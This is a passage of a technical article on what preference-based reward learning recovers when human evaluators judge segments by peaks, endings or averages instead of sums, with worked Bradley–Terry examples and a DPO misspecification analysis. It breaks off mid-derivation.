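# Reward identifiability when human evaluators do not sum over time

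## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what can be recovered when evaluators do sum

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards. This requires a rule that scores every step, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. For example, a person can recognise a good backflip without having a formula for it. Reward learning instead infers the rule from human judgements. In a common version, a person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program then searches for step-by-step rewards that would explain the person's choices.

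*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to deep neural networks. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

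A good score on a task shows only that the learned reward was good enough for that task. The evaluator may have had a different reward in mind, because many rewards may explain the same choices equally well. The number of such rewards, and whether the differences between them matter, depend on what the evaluator compares and how.

### States, policies and segments

Such an environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reward function gives the step reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. Some environments have terminal states, where the episode ends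 and no further reward follows.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a sequence of states and actions is the discounted sum of its step rewards, r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts for 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. A segment is a run of H steps, each a state and an action, that is shown to an evaluator.

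### The summed-reward model

To get from choices back to rewards, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the summed-reward model. Write G(σ) for the sum of the step rewards in segment σ. The probability that the evaluator prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is then

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp G(σ₁) / [exp G(σ₁) + exp G(σ₂)],

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of the choice equal the difference of the sums:

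ln [P / (1 − P)] = G(σ₁) − G(σ₂).

This applies the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, to sums of rewards. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose segment A has step rewards 1, 0 and 2, and segment B has 0, 2 and 0. The sums are 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the evaluator picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The step rewards are unknown in practice, so the program estimates them by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's choice. If the evaluator picks A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31. If the evaluator picks B, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.31. Christiano and colleagues average the two losses when the evaluator calls the segments equally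 good, and discard pairs that the evaluator cannot compare.

Let p be the share of many judgements of the same pair that favour A, and let d be the estimated difference of sums. The average loss is −p ln P(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P(d)). Its slope in d is P(d) − p, so the loss is smallest where the predicted probability P(d) equals the observed share p. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the best estimate is d = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99.

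*PrefO2O* (2026), a method for transferring learned preferences to new tasks, still sums the predicted rewards over a segment, feeds the sums into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises cross-entropy.

A more general version of the model multiplies the difference G(σ₁) − G(σ₂) by a constant β, which is larger for more consistent evaluators. Doubling every reward and halving β changes no choice probability, so if β is unknown, the comparisons determine the rewards only up to a positive factor. This factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

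### When two rewards count as the same

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns that last observation into a general definition. Let f be the function that takes a reward and returns the data it would produce, in unlimited quantity. For comparisons, f(r) is the full list of choice probabilities. Two rewards are in the same group when f(r₁) = f(r₂), and the division of all rewards into these groups is called the invariance partition of f. No amount of data can distinguish between rewards in the same group, so a learning program may end up with any of them.

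Now let g be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants from it, for instance the set of optimal policies. It has an invariance partition too. The data are good enough for the purpose when

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂),

so that every reward the program might land on gives the user the same answer. A reward is identifiable, in the sense that matters here, when unlimited data recover it up to changes that make no difference to the use in view.

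The best-known harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. For this purpose the step reward may also depend on the next state s′. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, that is zero at terminal states, and replace r(s,a,s′) by

r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps the added terms are [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]. The middle terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over an endless run with γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every course of action from s₀, so the best one stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from scaling, these are the only changes guaranteed to keep the same actions best whatever the environment. In a single known environment, many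 more changes are possible because they only need to keep the same actions best in each of its states.

### What comparisons determine

Using these definitions, Skalse and colleagues work out what can be learned about the reward from the comparisons of an evaluator who does sum, when the discount factor is known. Below, a comparison is "noisy" if the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and "noiseless" if the evaluator always prefers the larger sum.

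| Data, in unlimited quantity | What stays undetermined | Enough to find optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact return of every full episode (Theorem 3.7) | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at all initial states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all segments, of any length (3.8) | Nothing | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes (3.9) | Potential shaping with the same Φ at all initial states | Yes |
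| Noiseless comparisons of all segments (3.10) | At least the scale; in some environments, everything but the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of full episodes (3.11) | At least the scale and the shaping in 3.9; the full extent is unknown | Not always |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over full episodes (3.12) | Exactly the scale and the shaping in 3.9 | Yes |

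In every row, the data also do not determine the reward of steps that can never occur. If the evaluator sees only full episodes from the start, the same is true of steps that no episode can reach. These rewards do not affect any policy in the same environment.

The proof of Theorem 3.8 is short. Among "all segments" is the empty one, which has no steps and a sum of zero. Ask the evaluator to compare it with a segment made of a single step. The log-odds of preferring the step are then β times its reward, so

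r(s,a,s′) = (1/β) ln [P / (1 − P)].

If β is 1 and the evaluator prefers the step 88.1% of the time, the step's reward is 2. Repeating this calculation for every possible step gives the entire reward function. In symbols, f(r₁) = f(r₂) only if r₁(s,a,s′) = r₂(s,a,s′) for every possible step.

Full episodes are less informative because they have no such zero point. The evaluator's choices determine the difference in return between any two episodes, so they determine all the returns up to a common constant. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward change shifts the return of every episode by the same constant exactly when it is potential shaping with Φ(s) = k at every initial state. If Φ differed between two initial states, the returns of episodes starting from one would change relative to those starting from the other, and so would the choice probabilities. The remaining ambiguity does not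 affect planning in the same environment.

Surprisingly, the table shows that a perfect evaluator's comparisons reveal less about the reward than an erratic evaluator's. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that yields either 11 or −10, with equal chances. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the right choice. If the win were worth 9 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be right. In both cases, a noiseless evaluator who compares outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. This ranking is ordinal, meaning it gives the order of the rewards but not their sizes, and the right choice depends on the sizes.

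Knox and colleagues give a second example, which shows that the problem can arise without randomness. The numbers here are chosen for simplicity. At the start, an agent can either end the episode in one step with a reward of −3 or take a longer path of two steps with equal rewards. If each of the two steps has a reward of −1, the longer path is better (−2 against −3). If each has a reward of −2, the longer path is worse (−4 against −3). In both cases, a noiseless evaluator who sees one step at a time prefers the longer path's steps to the −3 step.

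Noise fixes this because evaluators make mistakes more often when the two options are closer in value. If the gamble is shrunk by a factor of ten, the win is worth either 1.1 or 0.9. A Bradley–Terry evaluator with β = 1 prefers the win to the safe result 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 1.1 and 71.1% of the time if it is worth 0.9, so enough repeated comparisons will distinguish the two cases. The frequencies therefore contain cardinal information, or information about size.

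The number of repetitions needed can be very large. At the original stakes, the same evaluator would wrongly choose the safe result about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. The theorem holds at both scales, but a real data set would probably be large enough to identify the reward only at the smaller one. Skalse and colleagues stress that the shape of the noise also matters. An evaluator who errs on one pair in ten, however far apart the options are, again reveals only their order. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer on top of the Bradley–Terry noise. The reward can still be recovered in principle, because the predicted probability, 0.05 + 0.9P, still rises with the difference in sums, but the 10% figure has to be right.

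### The constant that equal lengths hide

Theorem 3.8 relies on comparing a step with nothing, but experimenters normally ask people to compare two clips of the same length, H. Adding a constant c to every step reward then raises both sums by Hc, so their difference and the choice probabilities stay the same. In the earlier example, adding 5 per step turns sums of 3 and 2 into 18 and 17, and the model still predicts 0.731. Discounting within the clips does not make the constant identifiable, because both sums still rise by the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹). *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the Bradley–Terry model as identifying a reward up to translations. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

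With undiscounted sums, comparisons of equal-length segments can hide more than a constant shift in the reward, but only in some environments. If two rewards differ by δ(s,a) and produce the same comparisons of all H-step segments, δ must have the same total over every such segment. In a run of H + 1 steps, the first H steps and the last H steps share everything except the two ends, so δ is equal at those ends. Hence δ agrees on any two steps that can occur exactly H apart. These equalities make δ constant if the agent can get from any state to any other and the environment does not force it round a cycle whose length shares a factor with H. When these conditions fail, δ can vary. For example, in an environment that alternates strictly between two states, a bonus of 1 in one state and a penalty of 1 in the other cancel in every two-step segment, so comparing those segments cannot reveal them.

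The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, since every policy gains equally. It is also harmless when episodes never end and γ is below 1, because adding a constant is then a case of potential shaping. Setting Φ(s) = k in every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step, so choosing k = −c/(1 − γ) adds c. This argument fails when there are terminal states, because Φ has to be zero there.

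Adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the optimal behaviour when the agent can end the episode. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches an exit three steps away, with γ = 0.9. Leaving directly has a return of −2.71, and wandering forever has a return of −10. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes these returns to 2.71 and 10, so the optimal agent now avoids the exit, although no comparison of equal-length segments has changed. Knox and colleagues found this problem in grid worlds with a goal, where the summed-reward model performed catastrophically with both simulated and human preferences until they added a stopgap fix.

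Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, but their stated reason was that the moment an episode ends can leak information about the task. Another solution is to let segments run past the end of an episode and fix the reward there at zero. If one segment then has three steps before the episode ends and the other has one, adding a constant c to the reward at each of those steps shifts the log-odds by 2c, so the comparisons can reveal the constant.

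Knox and colleagues point out that one-step comparisons also cannot reveal the evaluator's discount factor, because a single step leaves nothing to discount, and that different discount factors can make different policies optimal. They note that the best-known uses of reward learning, in fine-tuning language models, have one-step segments.

### The assumption that the evaluator sums

All of these theorems assume that the evaluator sums rewards over steps. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that their undiscounted sum could be read as assuming the person is "indifferent about when things happen in the trajectory segment". Real people may instead give extra weight to the best moment or the ending, in which case the log-odds of their choices need not equal the difference in summed step rewards. When they differ, the summed-reward model is misspecified, meaning that it makes a false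 assumption about how the data arose, and the guarantees in the table no longer apply.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the same difficulty for programs that infer rewards from demonstrated behaviour. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will be entirely free of such errors, and ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. When rewards are learned from comparisons, the answer depends on what evaluators do instead of summing.

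## Rules by which evaluators turn moments into a verdict

An aggregation rule is the function an evaluator uses to turn the step rewards of a segment into one verdict. Write V(σ) for the verdict on segment σ. Suppose that choices still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with V in place of the sum:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = V(σ₁) − V(σ₂).

The summed-reward model is then the special case V = G. The table applies eight rules to two five-step segments, one whose rewards start high and fall and one whose rewards start at zero and rise. The constant g, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink and is 0.5 here.

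| Rule | Verdict on r₁, …, r_H | Fading: 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | Rising: 0, 0, 1, 4, 3 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ r_t | 10 | 8 | Fading |
| Average | (1/H) Σ r_t | 2 | 1.6 | Fading |
| Recency weighting | Σ g^(H−t) r_t | 2.56 | 5.25 | Rising |
| Primacy weighting | Σ g^(t−1) r_t | 5.19 | 0.94 | Fading |
| Best step (peak rule) | max r_t | 3 | 4 | Rising |
| Worst step | min r_t | 1 | 0 | Fading |
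| Last step | r_H | 1 | 3 | Rising |
| Peak-end | ½ (max r_t + r_H) | 2 | 3.5 | Rising |

An evaluator who sums picks the fading segment 88% of the time, compared with 18% for one who uses the peak-end rule. The peak is the most extreme step, so for an unpleasant experience it is the minimum rather than the maximum. Recency weighting is the plain sum when g = 1 and favours late steps more strongly as g falls. In this example, the preference flips only when g drops below about 0.88.

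Much of the psychological evidence concerns averaging. For segments of equal length H, the average is the sum divided by H, so an evaluator who averages ranks them the same way as one who sums, but chooses more noisily, as if β were 1/H. The two rules can rank segments differently when lengths differ. Three steps worth 2 each and five steps worth 2 each have sums of 6 and 10, but both have an average of 2. Recency weighting falls between summing and averaging. With g = 0.5, three steps worth 1 each give 1.75, five give 1.94, and no number of them gives more than 2.

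### Fixed weights and moving weights

Five of the eight rules are weighted sums, V = Σ w_t r_t, in which the weight w_t depends only on the position of the step. These are the sum, the average, recency weighting, primacy weighting and the last-step rule. The last-step rule gives the final step a weight of 1 and every other step a weight of 0, and is the limit of recency weighting as g approaches 0.

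The best-step, worst-step and peak-end rules do not have this form, because the weight moves to whichever step is the extreme one, so the effect of one step depends on all the others. Adding 1 to the third step of either segment in the table raises the verdict by 0.25 under recency weighting, whatever the other steps are worth, but does not change it under the peak rule. Raising that step from 2 to 5 in the fading segment does raise the peak verdict, by 2.

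In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) write the peak rule as a weighted sum by attaching the weights to ranks instead of positions. The best item gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. They can do this because they already know how much each person likes each item. A program that is still learning the rewards cannot first sort the steps by reward. If the weights are attached to positions, the log-odds remain a linear function of the unknown step rewards, as they are for the plain sum.

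### How well the rules describe people

Psychologists usually test such rules by asking people to rate how they feel from moment to moment and then to rate the whole experience. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short, plotless films, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some unpleasant. Each film had a long version and a short version, roughly the first third of the long one, and each student saw some films long and others short. The students moved a slider to show how they felt during each film, then marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

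The pleasant films lasted 36.5 seconds on average in the short version and 110.5 seconds in the long one, but the mean rating rose only from 49.7 to 52.9. Viewers who added up their pleasure over time should have rated the long versions much higher. Viewers felt roughly neutral by the end of the long film of a puppy playing with a flower, and they rated it slightly below the short one. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this insensitivity to length "duration neglect". In a second study, 96 people watched the same films and ranked them afterwards, and length again made little difference.

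This is good evidence against summing but weaker evidence about which moments people use instead. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose films that produced steady feelings, so the peak, the ending and the average were close together.

An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed, varied the moments more. Participants read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made by another person every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. The peak and final ratings together explained 94% of the variance in these judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. Participants reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. The cold-water experiment in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) is the best-known example of this preference.

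When the ratings are written as rewards, the extra rating lowers the sum from −15 to −19 but raises the peak-end verdict from −8 to −6. It also raises the average from −5 to −4.75, so the example rules out summing but doesn't distinguish the peak-end rule from the average.

The wider literature has not settled that question either. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end score and people's overall ratings. Duration had essentially no effect, and the beginning of an experience had a weaker effect than the peak and end, which counts against primacy weighting. But the average of all moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak-end score.

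Researchers can separate the rules by building the sequences in the laboratory. Lim and colleagues had 66 men rate the attractiveness of women in several hundred pictures, one at a time, and then rate their overall satisfaction with sequences of four pictures. The average of a man's picture ratings correlated at 0.72 with his rating of the sequence, compared with 0.51 for the best picture and 0.43 for the last. The peak-end score came second to the average. The order was similar for sequences of seven pictures, and the average also did best in a version where the men saw 100 pictures and periodically rated everything they had seen so far.

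Lim and colleagues also estimated the weights of the four positions as 0.23, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.28, so the last picture counted about 1.2 times as much as the first. Under recency weighting, that ratio corresponds to g ≈ 0.94, which is too mild to reverse the preference in the table above. When they weighted pictures by rank instead of position, the best picture counted about twice as much as the worst (0.38 against 0.18). Neither set of weights predicted the ratings significantly better than the plain average. On this evidence, people mostly average, giving slightly more weight to late items and good ones.

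Richer experiences give mixed results. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The students retold the story, rated how they had felt overall, and then rated each part of their retelling. Immediately after the film, the rating of the most positive part explained 41.9% of the variance in overall ratings, and the average rating of the parts explained 29.3%. The ending had no significant effect. About a week later, the average was the best predictor, explaining 46.2% of the variance, compared with 29.1% for the peak-end score. Because the students rated the parts after the whole, their overall rating may have influenced the ratings of the parts.

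Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, report clearer support for the peak-end rule. Thirty-two students learned four or eight words on a phone app and later rated each page while watching a replay. The peak-end score correlated with the overall rating at 0.76, and the average page rating at 0.31. The sessions lasted a few minutes at most and had a definite moment of completion, so they may suit the rule unusually well.

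Over longer periods, the average tends to predict ratings better than the peak-end rule does. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the average was the best predictor of how people rated whole days and holidays of 2 to 16 days. It also describes a study where peaks and endings predicted ratings soon after the event but lost their influence somewhere between three and seven weeks later. If delay weakens the peak-end rule, the rule should be strongest in settings like reward learning, where the delay is short. The contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues answered within seconds.

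Whether people average or judge by peaks and endings matters more for the summed-reward model than the fact that they don't sum. If they average, the model still ranks equal-length clips correctly, and duration neglect causes errors only when lengths differ, but if they judge by peaks and endings, the model is wrong even when lengths are equal.

### Ratings of search sessions

Search engine sessions provide another kind of evidence. A session is a series of queries with one purpose, so each query can serve as a step, and the useful results it returns as its reward. Chen, Dou and Mao (2024), in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation*, compared several scoring formulas with users' satisfaction ratings for 994 sessions, which averaged 3.4 queries. They counted a result as useful if the user clicked on it.

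| Session score | Rank correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Sums that give later queries less weight | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| The same sums divided by the number of queries | 0.31 and 0.32 |
| The same sums with extra recency weights | 0.35 and 0.35 |

The extra weight for query m out of M is e^(−λ(M−m)), which is recency weighting with g = e^(−λ). These weights give the highest correlations in the table, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier user studies that also found a recency effect. But averaging alone, without recency weights, gives most of the improvement over the raw sums. Recency weights also limit how much a long session's score can grow, so part of their advantage may come from correcting for length. Chen and colleagues' own measure gives later text less weight and divides the result by the score of an ideal session. It reached a correlation of 0.36, so a formula without recency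 weights can fit these ratings just as well.

### Why clips of an agent may be different

None of these studies measured how people compare clips of an agent. Participants mostly rated their own feelings or satisfaction, not an agent's behaviour. They also usually rated one episode at a time instead of choosing between two, and the episodes tended to last much longer than Christiano and colleagues' clips. Researchers have also programmed simulated teachers to favour late steps, but those experiments test how a learning method copes with such a bias, not whether people have it.

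The peak-end bias may be weaker with short clips. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which it disappeared when the task was easy and nothing distracted the participants, and a two-second clip puts little strain on memory. The last frame also may not feel like an ending. In a study that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Their feelings during the final conversation closely matched their overall view of the relationship if they believed it was ending that day, but not if they expected to meet again. Reward-learning clips often come from the middle of a longer run, and an evaluator who knows this may give the last frame no special weight.

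How experimenters present a segment could matter as much as its length. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, point out that watching a video is itself an experience that unfolds over time. The viewer has to remember the early part while watching the rest, so late and intense moments may gain weight. A static plot of the same behaviour shows every step at once. In one experiment that Lim and colleagues cite, participants showed a peak-end bias when they saw a series as numbers but not when they saw it as a graph, which fits this account.

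In their experiments, Bewley and Lecue played the two videos side by side in an endless loop and set no time limit, hoping to weaken the peak-end effect. They defend the assumption that people sum over time on the grounds that it is simple and mathematically convenient, and do not claim good psychological evidence for it.

### Two readings of the true reward

If an evaluator using the peak-end rule prefers the rising segment in the first table, whether that preference is a mistake depends on what "true reward" means.

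On the first reading, the sum of the step rewards is what matters, and the verdict distorts it. *Why our obsession with happy endings can lead to bad decisions* (Vestergaard, 2020) takes this view of a poker player who plays five rounds. Winning twice in the middle gives more enjoyment than winning once at the end, but people do not always realise this. If each win is worth 1, the two middle wins sum to 2 and the final win to 1, but the peak-end verdicts are 0.5 and 1. An agent trained to satisfy that verdict would give up a win. Likewise, the evaluator who prefers the rising segment gives up 2 units of reward.

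On the second reading, the verdict is what matters. In Bewley and Lecue's setup, the human has a "fitness" function that scores whole trajectories, the agent's goal is to maximise expected fitness, and the step reward is only a proxy for fitness. This view is natural for some tasks. For example, someone who asks a robot to park a car may care only about where the car ends up.

In other cases, it is open to dispute whether evaluators made a mistake. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They may have forgotten to count the extra years, or the value of a life may not be the sum of the value of its years.

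On the second reading, a summed reward may be unable to express the goal at all. For example, an evaluator who judges a sequence by its best step rates "good, good" and "good, dull" equally, and both above "dull, dull". The first two sequences have equal sums only if the good step and the dull step have the same reward, but then "dull, dull" has the same sum too.

The discussion below uses the first reading by default. This reading matches what a reinforcement-learning agent maximises, and it lets us define policy loss precisely as the true summed reward that the agent gives up because its evaluator judged by another rule.

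## What the summed-reward model converges to when its assumption is false

Fitting the summed-reward model produces a step reward whatever rule the evaluator follows. As the data grow without limit, the estimates converge to one step reward, called the fitted reward. If the evaluator sums, the fitted reward is the true reward, up to a constant that equal-length comparisons cannot determine. Otherwise, it is the step reward whose predictions are closest to the evaluator's choices, as measured by cross-entropy loss.

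### The closest model in the family

Take a single pair of segments. Let p be the share of judgements that favour the first segment and q the probability that the model predicts. The average loss splits into two parts:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, the entropy H(p), is the loss of a perfect prediction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

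which is the extra loss from predicting q instead of p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.731, a model that predicts 0.731 has an average loss of 0.582 and a model that predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so the divergence is 0.111.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the same decomposition for a whole data set. The expected loss is a constant plus the average divergence over pairs, weighted by how often evaluators compared each pair. The reward does not affect the constant, so minimising the loss means finding the member of the model family with the smallest average divergence. Statisticians call this a projection of the data onto the family.

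To illustrate the projection, suppose an evaluator judges two-step segments by their worst step, where a good step is worth 2 and a bad step is worth 0. The evaluator then scores "good, good" as 2 and both "good, bad" and "bad, bad" as 0. The summed-reward model has one adjustable quantity, the gap between the fitted rewards of a good and a bad step. If evaluators compare the three pairs of segments equally often, the best-fitting gap is 0.90, less than half the true gap of 2.

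| Pair | Evaluator prefers the first | Best fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "good, good" and "good, bad" | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| "good, good" and "bad, bad" | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| "good, bad" and "bad, bad" | 50.0% | 71.2% |

The model overestimates the difference in the last row and underestimates the other two. It cannot do better, because replacing a bad step with a good one must add the same amount to the sum every time.

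The fitted gap also depends on which pairs the experimenter chooses. It would be 2, the correct value, with only the first pair, 1 with only the second, and 0 with only the third. Mixtures of pairs give values in between, even though the evaluator and the true reward stay the same.

### Two ways for the assumption to be false

The summed-reward model assumes that choices depend on the difference between two scores and that each score is a sum of step rewards. Either assumption can be false while the other is true.

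Pukdee and colleagues show that a score exists exactly when the odds of preferring A to B equal h(A)/h(B) for some positive function h. The log-odds of A over C then equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Pooling different evaluators can break this rule. Suppose half of the evaluators sum and half judge by the best step, and they compare segments with rewards (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Those who judge by the best step are indifferent, because it is 2 in every segment. In the pooled choices, the log-odds are 0.80 for the first segment over the second and 0.80 for the second over the third, but only 1.05 for the first over the third, so no set of scores reproduces all three.

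*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such unrecorded influences on a choice "hidden context". It proves that if each option's score is fitted independently and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank the options by average win rate. This is a voting rule called the Borda count, and it can let a majority's mild preference outweigh a minority's strong one. The theorem does not carry over directly to the summed-reward model, because segments that share steps cannot have independent scores.

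Pukdee and colleagues tested what happens when no set of scores fits the comparisons. They gave 16 items known scores and generated comparisons from them. For a second data set, they shifted the choice probabilities around cycles, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A slightly more often than the scores implied. Each item's gain in one comparison offset its loss in another, so the projection stayed at the original scores. They then trained neural networks on both data sets.

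| Comparisons | Score error, ordinary data | Score error, cyclic data | Probability error, ordinary data | Probability error, cyclic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

Although the learned scores approached the same target in both cases, the predicted probabilities stayed much further from the true ones on the cyclic data. This supports the theorem, but it isn't evidence that the projection is a good reward, because the experiment was designed so that the projection equaled the original scores.

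Peak and peak-end evaluators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula violate only the second assumption. Their choices follow a score, the verdict V, so their log-odds add up exactly along chains of comparisons. A model with a free score for every segment would recover V exactly, up to a constant. All of the error comes from forcing V into a sum of step rewards, so checking the data for cycles would not reveal the problem. A better sign is that the same change to one step affects the verdict in some segments but not in others, like the exchange of a bad step for a good one in the first table.

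### The same projection in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward, provides another example of a family that is too small. DPO treats the policy itself as a reward function, in which a response has a high implicit reward if the policy makes it more likely than the starting model did. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO projects the true reward onto the implicit rewards that the policy family can express. This projection weights the divergence for each pair by the number of times that pair was compared.

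In one example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to make the first more likely than the third. The policy then favours the first response over the second, even though the second has the highest true reward. At θ = 0.1, the average true reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. If most comparisons are between the first and the second, θ becomes negative and the policy improves.

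We can calculate how lopsided the data must be from the slope of the loss at θ = 0. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal occurs once comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the total. The evaluators in this example follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and the data are unlimited, so neither noise nor a shortage of data causes the reversal. Requiring segment scores to be sums of step rewards restricts them in the same way that θ restricts the implicit rewards.

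The choice of pairs can matter even more when users disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with personal utilities. They compare the trained policy's average utility with the best achievable when policies must stay close to a starting policy. In the worst case, fitting a single reward and optimising it falls short of the best by a factor that grows exponentially with β, the consistency of the users' choices. If the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way, this factor can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed β. These worst-case results hold even with unlimited data, but they do not indicate how large the loss usually is.

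### From divergence to squared error

The projection rarely has a closed formula, which makes it hard to see how an aggregation rule distorts the reward. It becomes simpler when the log-odds are small. Let v be the true log-odds of a choice and d the log-odds that the model predicts. Then

KL ≈ (v − d)²/8.

The slope of the loss with respect to d is the predicted probability minus the observed share, so it is zero at d = v. The curvature is P(d)(1 − P(d)), which equals 1/4 when the two options are evenly matched. Near its minimum, a smooth function rises by about half its curvature times the squared distance from the minimum, so the loss here rises by about (d − v)²/8.

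For v = 0.2 and d = 0, the divergence is 0.00498 and the approximation is 0.00500. For v = 1 and d = 0.5, they are 0.026 and 0.031. Minimising the average divergence is then nearly the same as fitting the log-odds by least squares. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines one of its scores for ranking language models as the least-squares projection of the log-odds. This score equals the Bradley–Terry score if the Bradley–Terry model is true, and it still has a clear meaning if the model is false.

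### The fitted reward as an average over positions

The formula derived here gives the fitted reward for any aggregation rule if we further assume that the steps x₁, …, x_H of a segment are independent draws from one distribution and that the two segments in a pair are independent of each other.

Write r̂ for the fitted reward and Ĝ(σ) for its sum over segment σ. Least squares minimises the average of

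{[V(σ₁) − Ĝ(σ₁)] − [V(σ₂) − Ĝ(σ₂)]}².

This is the squared difference between two independent draws of V − Ĝ, so its average is twice the variance of V − Ĝ over single segments. The fit therefore minimises that variance.

Now let m_t(x) be the expected verdict on a segment given that its step t is x. Subtract from V the parts that depend on one step alone, m_t(x_t) − E[V] for each t. What remains is uncorrelated with every function of a single step, so no choice of r̂ can reduce it. Because the steps are independent, the rest of the variance is a sum over positions:

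Var(V − Ĝ) = Σ_t Var[m_t(x_t) − r̂(x_t)] + a term that does not involve r̂.

A model with a separate reward function for each position could match every m_t. The summed-reward model uses the same r̂ at every position, and the single function closest to all of them in squared error is their average:

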